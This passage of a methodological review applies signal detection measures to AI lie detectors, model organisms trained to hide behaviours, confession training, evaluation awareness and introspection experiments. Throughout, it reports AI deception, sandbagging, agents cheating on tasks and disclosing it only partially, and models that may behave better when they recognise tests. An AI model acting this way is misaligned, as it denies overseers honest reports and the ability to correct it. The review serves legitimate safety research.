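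Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so these correlations do not prove that lies by more capable models are easier to distinguish. Part of the rise in the judge's balanced accuracy probably reflects whether it had any reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was between .52 and .60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out reasoning before they answer, and at least .74 for every other model.

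### Thirteen models trained to hide something

A model that lies because of its training may differ from one that lies on request. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to hide seven behaviours, leaving out one combination of model and behaviour that did not produce consistent lying. Some held a fixed belief about the user's gender but denied knowing it. Others made up citations on AI safety, promoted themselves, or deliberately gave wrong answers to mathematics questions in English but not in other languages.

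To train each model, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the base model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions. Another model edited these for consistency. The researchers then trained the base model on the edited texts without the system prompt, so that it would behave this way unprompted.

A model with a secret about gender answered 78 questions about the user's gender, where it should lie. It also answered 80 matched control questions about things like the user's age or hair colour, where "I don't know" is honest. A detector that flags every denial of knowledge would also flag the honest ones.

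The table shows median results for the three detectors that do not read reasoning. The last column gives the highest balanced accuracy possible at each detector's AUROC on trained lies, assuming the scores for lies and truths are normally distributed with equal variance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold, trained lies |
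|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | .85 | .52 | .91 | .75 | about .68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | .81 | .65 | .87 | .75 | about .68 |
| Unrelated questions | .85 | .50 | .93 | .62 | about .59 |

All three detectors discriminated less well on trained lies. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but this overstates how much discrimination it lost. With a better threshold, its balanced accuracy could have been about .68, so roughly half of the drop comes from the threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe had the highest balanced accuracy of the three, and Cooney and colleagues write that it retained the most signal, but its AUROC on trained lies was the same as the Apollo probe's. Its advantage over the Apollo probe was a threshold that carried over better from ordinary answers to those about hidden behaviour.

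To test whether training caused the drop, the researchers gave the untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender secret. The Apollo probe was still at chance, with a balanced accuracy of .50 and an AUROC of .68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even in an untrained model. The Did-You-Lie probe reached .85 with an AUROC of at least .90, so its poorer results on the trained versions are more likely to be an effect of the training.

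The judge had a balanced accuracy of .82 on the trained models, far above the other detectors. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, so the models learned to state their secrets in the text that the judge reads. One model, for instance, reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny this, and then denied it. The researchers also hadn't told the models to hide anything from a monitor. The .82 is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would detect lies from models that don't write down that they are lying.

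### A threshold set on tokens instead of answers

While rebuilding the Apollo probe, Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code released with the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe scores each token and averages the scores over an answer, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold that 1% of the averages for harmless answers exceed. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and chose the value that 1% of those scores exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the hit rate on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

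The correction lowered the hit rate, so the original threshold must have been too lenient. This is surprising because averages usually vary less than single tokens, which should make a threshold based on tokens too strict. Differences in answer length could explain it. Suppose 97 harmless answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and three short ones have 10 tokens each, with average scores of 2, 3 and 4. The short answers supply only 30 of the 19,430 tokens, so the value that 1% of tokens exceed is below 1. A threshold set there flags all three short answers, a false-alarm rate of at least 3%. The correct threshold for a 1% rate lies between 3 and 4 and flags only one answer.

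An error like this looks like better discrimination because the researcher calculates d' from the intended false-alarm rate instead of the real one. A hit rate of 96% with 1% false alarms gives a d' of 4.1, while 73.2% with 1% gives 2.9. The probe, its scores and its AUROC are the same in both cases. If the scores for lies and harmless answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that catches 96% of the lies would flag about 12% of harmless answers. Researchers can catch this mistake by counting how many answers the finished detector flags in a new sample of harmless answers.

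A correctly calculated threshold guarantees a 1% false alarm rate only for the kind of answer used to set it. If it was set using honest answers to everyday instructions, it may flag more or less than 1% of honest answers to accusing questions, because those answers may score higher or lower.

### Detectors that learn something else

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests several kinds of lie so that researchers can check whether a detector works beyond its training data. In some tests, models deny a secret they acquired in training. In others, a harmful context leads a model to answer incorrectly a question it can answer correctly, or to deny knowing how to do something dangerous. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and log-probability classifiers performed near chance on many of these tests.

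A probe can catch most lies and still be worse than chance at ranking them above honest answers. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. On wrong answers given in a harmful context, one probe caught 76% of the lies at the default threshold. But its AUROC was .31, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the probe would have flagged about 92% of the honest answers too.

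When models denied having dangerous knowledge, most probes had an AUROC between .12 and .19. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents such a denial in the opposite way to a fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probes had learned to detect confident, detailed claims, which are rare in denials. Probes trained on part of the same dataset separated lies from truths in the rest with an AUROC of about .95, so the activations differed between the two, though not necessarily because of the lying itself.

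Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar limit after training models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. They gathered about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including role-play, false denials of ability and agreement with a mistaken user. AUROC rose from .60 to .95 on the types of lie included in training. On other types it stayed between .70 and .75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Moving the threshold would not have closed the gap between the types of lie included in training and the others.

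The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. Training on false claims of being unable to handle text drawings helped them spot deliberate mistakes in chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Some of the published examples suggest why. The prompt in the honest chess example describes a strong player, while the prompt in the dishonest one threatens the model with deletion if it plays too well. A detector could learn to recognise the threat and score well without detecting a lie. A fair control would keep the threat and have the model play honestly.

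A control can expose such a shortcut. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and they also separated honest texts by different models, even though there was no sandbagging to detect.

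### When a model believes its false statement

All of these tests assume that the researchers know which statements are lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, in which case it is mistaken rather than lying. Or it may have learned to produce the sentence automatically, without any belief about the sky. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The developers of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

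Belief verification means checking for the hidden belief in situations where the model has no reason to conceal it. Cooney and colleagues took models trained to hide a belief about the user's gender and asked them to translate first-person sentences into French, where some word forms depend on the speaker's gender. On tasks of this kind, the models based on Qwen 3.5 used the trained gender 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 used it 78% of the time. Even a consistent model would score below 100%, because many of the tasks can be answered without mentioning gender. The models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. An older model trained to believe that the user was female assumed a male user in 23% of cases, so its denials are poor examples of lies.

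A model's confession is weaker evidence. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many earlier model organisms, about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. It confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

Wrong labels distort both d' and c, as they do for guard models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real lies and flags 5% of honest statements, which gives a d' of 2.9 and a c of +0.2. Now suppose that in 30% of the supposed lies, the model believed what it said. If the detector treats these like other honest statements, its measured hit rate falls to 64.5% and its measured d' to 2.0, while its measured c rises to +0.6. Even a perfect detector would have a measured hit rate of only 70%.

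The error can also inflate a bad detector's score. A program that only checks facts would flag every false statement, including those the model believes. If the benchmark labels all of them as lies, the program gets full credit without any information about what the model believes.

Label error rates as high as 30% are realistic. In the *Liars' Bench* test that puts models in a harmful context, a model counts as lying if it contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues had another model review this data for Llama 3.3 70B, and the reviewing model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest samples. They estimate that about a third of the underlying multiple-choice questions have faulty answer keys. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about 25% changed. For one type of sycophancy, 46% changed, partly because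 models sometimes switch answers at random, which looks like yielding to the user.

Better verification limits which lies researchers can test. To label a statement as a lie, they must first show what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is already a form of lie detection. Their tests can include only beliefs that show up somewhere, in the model's reasoning or in a task such as translation. The tests would miss lies about a belief that the model hid everywhere, so a detector's measured hit rate may overstate how well it catches the lies that are hardest to find.

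## Can models predict their own refusals and recognise tests?

Lie detectors would matter less if models described their own behaviour accurately when asked. Refusal is convenient for testing this because researchers can ask a model whether it would refuse a request, then send the request and check the prediction, without having to infer a hidden belief.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, did this with 300 requests on ten sensitive subjects, ranging from harmless educational questions to openly harmful demands. Each request came in three wordings. A model predicted whether it would refuse, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then received the same request in a new conversation. Partial refusals counted as refusals. A predicted refusal is a hit if the model then refuses and a false alarm if it doesn't. The last column of the table is calculated from the published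 figures.

| Model | d' | c | Accuracy | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 96.4% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 98.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 76.3% | 94% |

Llama has a much higher d' than GPT-5.2 but predicts its refusals less accurately. Gondil attributes this to Llama's low threshold for predicting a refusal. If refusals and answers were equally common, the best threshold would give 95% accuracy at Llama's d' and 88% at GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's actual accuracy is close to the maximum for its d', while Llama's is far below.

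The threshold also matters for the two Claude models. Gondil describes Sonnet 4.5's higher accuracy as an improvement between generations, but Sonnet 4.5 has a slightly lower d' than Sonnet 4. The published values imply that Sonnet 4 predicted about 99% of its refusals and gave false alarms on 9% of the requests it answered. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates are about 90% and 2.5%. Because both models answered roughly three quarters of the requests, accuracy favours the model with fewer false alarms.

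### Checking Llama's figures

Llama's d' and c imply a hit rate of 99.4% and a false-alarm rate of 21.6%. Given those rates, an overall accuracy of 80.0% means that Llama refused in roughly 80 of its 1,070 replies, or about 8%.

Gondil's results by type of request suggest that Llama refused a much higher share of requests. Its predictions were right 68.7% of the time for requests it consistently answered and 98.9% of the time for requests it consistently refused. For its overall accuracy to be 80%, Llama must have refused about 40% of the requests. The 68.7% figure also implies a false-alarm rate of about 31%, not 21.6%. Gondil writes that most requests fall into Llama's "harmful" category because it predicts refusal so often, but that category is supposed to depend on what Llama did, not on what it predicted.

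Llama's lead over GPT-5.2 is uncertain under either account. If Llama refused about 80 times, its 99.4% hit rate is a perfect score after the loglinear correction. A single missed refusal would have lowered d' from 3.29 to 2.9, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.3 to 4.3. If Llama refused 40% of the time, its d' was about 2.8. Under both accounts, Llama had a strong tendency to predict refusal.

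### The fall at the "safety boundary"

Gondil reports that d' drops by 40% to 75% for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's d' falls from 1.78 for "safe" requests to 0.51 for "leaning safe" ones. But with three wordings per request, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The "safe" category, defined as 0% to 20% refusals, contains only requests that the model never refused, so it has no refusals to count as hits or misses.

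The loglinear correction hides this problem. It turns zero hits in zero cases into 0.5/1, a hit rate of 50%. Since z(.50) is 0, d' reduces to −z(FA). GPT-5.2 was right about 96.4% of its "safe" requests, so its false-alarm rate was 3.6% and −z(.036) is 1.80, almost exactly the published d' of 1.78. That d' is therefore a false-alarm rate on another scale, and comparing it with 0.51 doesn't measure a difference in discrimination.

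The "leaning" categories contain both outcomes, but they are hard to predict because they include only requests whose outcome changed from one wording to another. To the extent that chance decided those outcomes, no predictor could do well. Always predicting a request's more common outcome would score 66.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0% and 69.1% in the two categories, and the Claude models scored between 75% and 79%. Gondil acknowledges that variable behaviour is inherently harder to predict. The paper also treats the fact that almost no requests had refusal rates between 40% and 60% as informative, but three wordings cannot produce such a rate.

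The harm levels that Gondil assigned in advance allow a fairer comparison because they do not depend on the outcomes. Requests at level 4 of 5, "likely harmful", had a refusal rate of 57%, and Sonnet 4 mispredicted 20.7% of them, mostly by expecting refusals that did not happen. If the 57% is Sonnet 4's own rate, as its totals suggest, its d' at this level was roughly 2 to 2.5, compared with 3.5 overall. Discrimination seems to weaken where refusal and compliance are both common, and the higher overall figure is partly due to requests at the extremes.

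A high d' here also doesn't prove self-knowledge. A model could judge that a request is harmful and assume that any similar model would refuse it. Researchers could test for this by asking each model to predict another model's refusals. If it predicted them as well as its own, they could explain its success without assuming it has special access to itself.

The definition of refusal changes the ranking. When only full refusals count, accuracy falls by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models and by 0.3 points for Llama. GPT-5.2 drops to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%. Gondil attributes this to Claude and GPT often declining only part of a request, while Llama tends to refuse or answer outright.

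That explanation does not account for the size of GPT-5.2's drop. Under the wider definition, GPT-5.2 predicted about 350 refusals and missed 55. For its accuracy to fall to 56.8%, it must have predicted no more than about 20 of its full refusals and missed at least 35, while predicting refusal for about 40% of its other replies. Its d' would then be negative. More likely, the automatic classifier did not reliably separate full from partial refusals. Gondil spot-checked 100 replies but reported agreement only for clearly safe requests.

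### Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Confidence ratings can also be used to measure how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call this type 2 discrimination, and call the ability to tell the cases themselves apart type 1. Sonnet 4.5's confidence is useful for type 2 discrimination, since its predictions were right 98.3% of the time when it was fully confident and about 80% of the time otherwise. An operator could send the less confident predictions to a person for review.

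Llama was right more often when it was less confident, and about 200 of its roughly 214 errors came with the highest confidence rating. Gondil describes this as poor calibration, meaning that stated confidence does not match accuracy. But calibration differs from type 2 discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. That person is badly overconfident, yet the ratings separate right from wrong perfectly. Lowering all of Llama's ratings would not fix its discrimination, because the ratings would stay in the same order.

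A common measure of type 2 discrimination is the type 2 AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. Its drawback is that it rises with type 1 discrimination. Suppose two observers each set their threshold at the midpoint and base their confidence entirely on how far the evidence lies from it. Both use all the available information, but the observer with a d' of 1 has a type 2 AUROC of .66, while the observer with a d' of 3 has one of .90.

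The measure meta-d', which *Rescaling confidence* (2026) credits to Maniscalco and Lau in 2012, corrects for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d'/d'

A model with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information the model used to answer.

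Servajean and Servajean applied the measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about .65 to .90, so the ratings were informative but always fell short of the ideal.

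M-ratio and type 2 AUROC sometimes gave different results. GPT-5's M-ratio was about the same in all three tasks, but its type 2 AUROC rose and fell with its d'. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower type 2 AUROC. Ranking the two models by type 2 AUROC would have put DeepSeek ahead because its task was easier.

The M-ratio is not fully independent of d' or of a general tendency towards high ratings, according to recent work that Servajean and Servajean cite, and it still assumes equal normal distributions. Servajean and Servajean's tasks concerned sentences, so their results do not show how well a model's confidence would track predictions about its own behaviour.

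The same study also tested selective influence in another way. When a prompt said that one of the two answers carried a high risk, GPT-5 gave that answer less readily in every task, and c was always beyond 0.6 in the expected direction. In most comparisons d' changed little, but in one of GPT-5's comparisons it differed by 41%.

### Asking whether a conversation is a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than with real users. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, but the question suggests the answer "yes". Unless the evaluation also includes transcripts from real use, a high rate of "yes" could reflect either good recognition or a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the transcript shows.

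*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment (real use). Each of 12 judge models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. AUROC ranged from .76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to .89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family.

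Judges often mistook real use for a test, and how often depended on which model had written the replies. Three leading judges gave test transcripts an average raw score above .83 on a subset of the benchmarks. But in a separate experiment that used only deployment transcripts, average scores were .41 for transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5, .53 for those by GPT models and .60 for those by Gemini models.

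In that experiment, six models judged about 50 transcripts from each of the six. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, and which model judged it explained 27.08%. Since every transcript came from deployment, the second figure reflects differences in how readily judges give false alarms. The interaction between writer and judge explained only 3.21%, so the judges largely agreed about which writers sounded as if they were being tested.

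Li and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the writers' style. They cut each conversation down to the user's first message and the reply. With the original replies, Opus 4.5's conversations had the lowest scores of the six. When the judges replaced those replies with their own, the conversations with Opus 4.5's user messages had the highest scores. Having the judge regenerate only the last nine messages of full conversations did not help, and the writer still explained about 10% of the variance.

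The wording of the questions matters as well. The researchers wrote or adapted 20 questions and, for each judge, chose the combination of up to five that gave the best AUROC on a fifth of the transcripts. No question suited all six judges whose selections they list, and the one chosen most often worked no better than chance for GPT-5.4. Using a fixed set chosen for an earlier model instead lowered AUROC by up to .08, although for three judges it did as well as the tailored set. This comparison slightly favours the tailored sets, because the reported AUROCs include the transcripts used to choose them from more than 20,000 possible combinations.

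Questions about a transcript's motive and its origin can also measure different things. On some software and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave measuring performance as the motive, but at least 89% of its answers about the origin of the same transcripts pointed to a test. One transcript included a request for a financial spreadsheet and a statement that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the realistic work.

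### What AUROC removes and what it leaves

Li and colleagues chose AUROC because of the bias towards answering "yes". A bias that is equally strong on every transcript doesn't change their ranking, and so doesn't change AUROC, but one that varies between transcripts can. For example, two normal distributions with equal variance and a d' of 1.5 give an AUROC of .86. If the question makes real conversations look more test-like by an extra half a standard deviation, d' falls to 1.0 and AUROC to .76. If it does this to the tests instead, AUROC rises to .92. The researchers acknowledge that using AUROC would not remove such a bias.

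Even a uniform pull can affect their scores, because each answer is only "test" or "real". With a single question and a d' of 2, the area is .84 if the threshold is at the midpoint. If the pull lowers c to −1.5, the judge answers "test" for 99% of tests and 69% of real conversations, and the area falls to .65. Using several questions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Recording the model's probability for each answer would preserve differences that yes-or-no answers lose.

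Coarse scores also make the effect of the researchers' correction for the writer's style harder to interpret. The researchers adjust the scores of deployment transcripts towards the pattern for the judge's own model family and give the adjusted value a weight of 10%. This raised AUROC by .03 to .07. But five questions allow only six possible scores, so many tests and real conversations tie at 1. Lowering a real conversation from 1 to .98 ranks it below every test it had tied with, which raises AUROC. If 70% of tests and 15% of real conversations had scored 1, breaking those ties alone would add .05. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with style. The range of .76 to .89 comes from uncorrected scores.

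The transcripts differ in other ways that a judge could use. Many of the tests are short questions and answers, while many of the deployment transcripts are coding sessions. Labelling every chat a test and every agent session real would give an AUROC of .60. Some labels are also doubtful. The deployment set includes 20 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, which people wrote to probe a model, and the dataset Real Toxicity Prompts supplies items to both sides. A judge that recognises such items in the deployment set as tests gets a lower score.

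Finally, the method assumes that a judge answers honestly. It measures only what a model can recognise when asked, not whether the model considers the possibility of a test unprompted or acts on it.

### Confessions need innocent cases too

Researchers also ask models to report their own misbehaviour. In these tests, the misbehaviour is the signal and a confession is a "yes" response. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents had cheated on a task. The agents recognised the conflict with their instructions in their reasoning in 97% of episodes, but told the user at least part of what they had done in only 55%. The 55% is a hit rate, and judging how informative these disclosures are also requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often agents that did not cheat report cheating.

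OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report on whether its answer followed instructions. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. OpenAI counts both missed and false confessions, but its headline figure covers only missed ones. The model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is a share of all answers, so the proportion of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if half the answers broke them and 44% if a tenth did.

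A follow-up by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, reports that after a newer round of training, the model confessed more often when it had misbehaved, while its reports changed little when it had not. Better discrimination would produce this pattern, but so could a lower threshold for confessing. A lower threshold raises false alarms as well as hits, but the rise in false alarms can be easy to miss when they are rare. With a d' of 2, lowering the threshold c from 2 to 1 raises hits from 16% to 50% and false alarms only from 0.1% to 2.3%. The model also shifted mainly from saying it was unsure to admitting the fault, as it would with a lower threshold.

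On one test of deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to become less frequent. In most cases that appeared to lack a confession, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. The result therefore depends on how much a confession has to include.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) report both rates for a different method in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it four longer tasks, with 20 runs that included a secret aim and 20 that did not. Before training, the model never admitted to the aim. Afterwards, its F1 was .98 and its false confession rate was between 0% and 1%, which implies a hit rate of about 97% and a d' above 4.

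The control runs are not fully matched because they lacked both the secret and the order to keep it. A model could therefore answer "yes" whenever its instructions mention confidentiality. A better control would include an order to keep something harmless secret. However, the model did more than react to the order, since further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret aim. The training also reduced the model's compliance with system prompts in general from 72% to 61%, which may have helped it break the secrecy order.

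Secrets acquired in training are harder to extract. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that make a model describe behaviour it has learned. An investigating agent with this tool identified the hidden behaviour of 59% of 56 models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the test had no comparison group, and the agent could make ten guesses about each model. In a separate test with a comparison group, two models trained to underperform reported doing so in 33.0% of their answers, while models with other hidden behaviours made the same claim in 15.8%, which gives a d' of only 0.56.

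Putting the same questions to an untrained copy of the model provides a closer control. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes reports behaviour it never learned. They also questioned a version trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to hide that it does so. "Yes" was the correct answer for the trained model on eleven of their yes-or-no questions, and it said "yes" to three of them. The untrained model, which had not learned this behaviour, said "yes" to four.

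## When a model says it noticed a change inside itself, is it just saying yes?

When researchers ask a model about something it learned in training, they often can't be sure what it learned. They can avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state themselves. In a concept-injection experiment, they add the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything.

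Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words. Lindsey then multiplied the result by a strength factor and added it at one layer while the model answered another prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

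Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection layer and strength. To succeed, a model had to claim a detection before mentioning the injected concept, name that concept, and write coherently. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed a detection in 100 trials.

If the hit rate is 20%, and the loglinear correction turns 0 false alarms in 100 trials into a rate of 0.5%, d' is about 1.7 and c is about +1.7. These values suggest moderate discrimination with a strong bias towards answering "no". The estimates are rough, because choosing the best layer and strength raises the hit rate, while requiring the model to name the concept lowers it.

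### Why zero false alarms is not enough

Sham trials cannot show whether the injection itself makes a model more likely to say "yes", so the experiment also needs an unrelated question whose answer is "no".

Let L₀ be the model's preference for "yes" on a sham trial, measured as its raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". Suppose an injection adds a general push towards "yes", b, and an effect specific to the question about injected thoughts, s. The preference on an injected trial is then:

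L = L₀ + b + s

Comparing injected trials with sham trials measures b + s, so d' can be large even if s is 0. On the unrelated question, the same injection should add only b, so:

net signal = shift on the detection question − shift on the unrelated question = s

Lindsey ran a version of this control on Opus 4.1. At the strength used in the main experiment, injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lindsey also checked whether the model claimed detections only so that it could mention the concept. When told it could discuss any concept if it had detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

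However, counting "yes" answers can miss a push. If a model's preference starts at −3, a push of 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 5% to 50%. If it starts at −10, the same push raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.09%, and a few hundred trials would probably contain no "yes". The preference may start that low on questions with absurdly obvious answers. The control is informative only if the preference starts at a similar level for both questions, or if researchers measure the preference itself.

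An injection's push toward "yes" is easier to detect with a question that the model sometimes answers "yes" without an injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers hinted at the concept. The model may have detected something it could not name, or the injection may have made it more inclined to report something unusual.

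### A small model with an equal push on every question

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) directly measured the preference for saying yes in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept only while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model's "adjusted detection accuracy" was 97.3%, where chance is 50%.

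They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At that layer and strength, the preference for "yes" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at .999, and the average net signal was −0.01. By this measure, the apparent detection came entirely from a general push towards "yes".

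The 97.3% is also not the share of trials in which the model answered "yes", because the researchers subtracted the model's starting preference, −3.96, before scoring each trial. Adding the shift of 3.19 to that preference gives −0.77, so on average the model still preferred "no".

The two shifts are suspiciously similar. From layer 16 onwards, where changing the injection's strength had little effect, both stayed near −0.4. Different questions would not normally share such an offset. If the offset comes from how the researchers calculated the shifts, some of the similarity may be an artefact.

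### The same figures with opposite conclusions

Three of the same researchers repeat the result in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a paper on training models to detect injections. In the main text, they report a correlation of .999 and a net signal of −0.006, and again conclude that injections make the model more likely to say "yes". But in an appendix, they give the same two figures for a different set of layers and strengths, and conclude that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine detection.

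The two passages define "net signal" differently. In the main text, it is the difference between the two shifts, so a value near zero means that injections shifted the answers to both questions equally. In the appendix, it is the preference for "yes" over "no" on a single question, and the −0.006 is for the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". A preference of zero on that question would mean that the injected model favoured neither answer, which would suggest a strong push towards "yes".

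The data shown support the main text's conclusion. The graph in the main text shows that the two shifts are equal, even where both are large. The appendix's conclusion would make sense if −0.006 were the change in the control preference, because the control answers would then not have moved. The correlation cannot show which conclusion is right, because two shifts can be perfectly correlated even if one is ten times the size of the other.

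### Which sentence was altered?

A forced-choice test avoids the push towards "yes" because the model has to pick one of several options. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into its activations for one of them, and asked which one. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. If the evidence for each sentence is normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to a d' of about 2.9. When the researchers injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, which gives a d' of about 1.4. The model could do both tasks only when the injection was at an early layer.

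These results are for the best combinations of layer and strength. Averaged over all the combinations tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, the same model located the sentence 16.8% of the time. Training on this task raised Llama 3.2 1B's average from 9.6% to 60.6%. The paper also reports that the skill transferred to comparing strengths, where the average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But chance is 50% on that task, so on average the model went from favouring the weaker injection to performing at about chance.

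Forced choice may have its own bias, because an altered sentence may stand out and make its number a likelier answer to any question about the sentences. Hahami and colleagues found that every attention head in the layer just after the injection pointed to the altered sentence. Asking the model to pick any sentence would test this explanation. If it picked the altered one as often as in the forced-choice task, it would be responding to the injection but not necessarily recognising it as one. The localisation prompt also attributes the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" to the model, so it cannot show whether the model would claim a detection on its own.

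### Larger models and questions about having hands

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies to injected prompts, and Llama did so in 4% to 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm on runs without an injection.

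The researchers asked 20 unrelated questions and found little sign of a general bias toward answering "yes". One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" in 23% of injected trials.

A prompt-specific push toward "yes" would affect only questions that resemble the one about injected thoughts. To test for this, Lederman and Mahowald kept the prompt's structure, including the statement that half the trials were controls, but asked about things that could not be true. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%.

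The apparent discrimination depends heavily on the comparison used. Qwen's detection rate at layer 30, averaged over strengths, was 54%. Compared with 0 false alarms in 30 untouched runs, this gives a d' of about 2.2. Using the false-alarm rate from the cow question instead gives a d' of about 1.1, and using the rate from the hands question gives about 0.7. The last two figures are rough because they assume that the model has the same initial bias against answering "yes" to each question.

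In another control, the injected Qwen had to judge whether a different model, shown only in a transcript, had received an injection. It had no evidence about this, but at many layers it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself. Its detection claims at those layers are therefore poor evidence of introspection. At some earlier layers, it said "yes" more often about itself.

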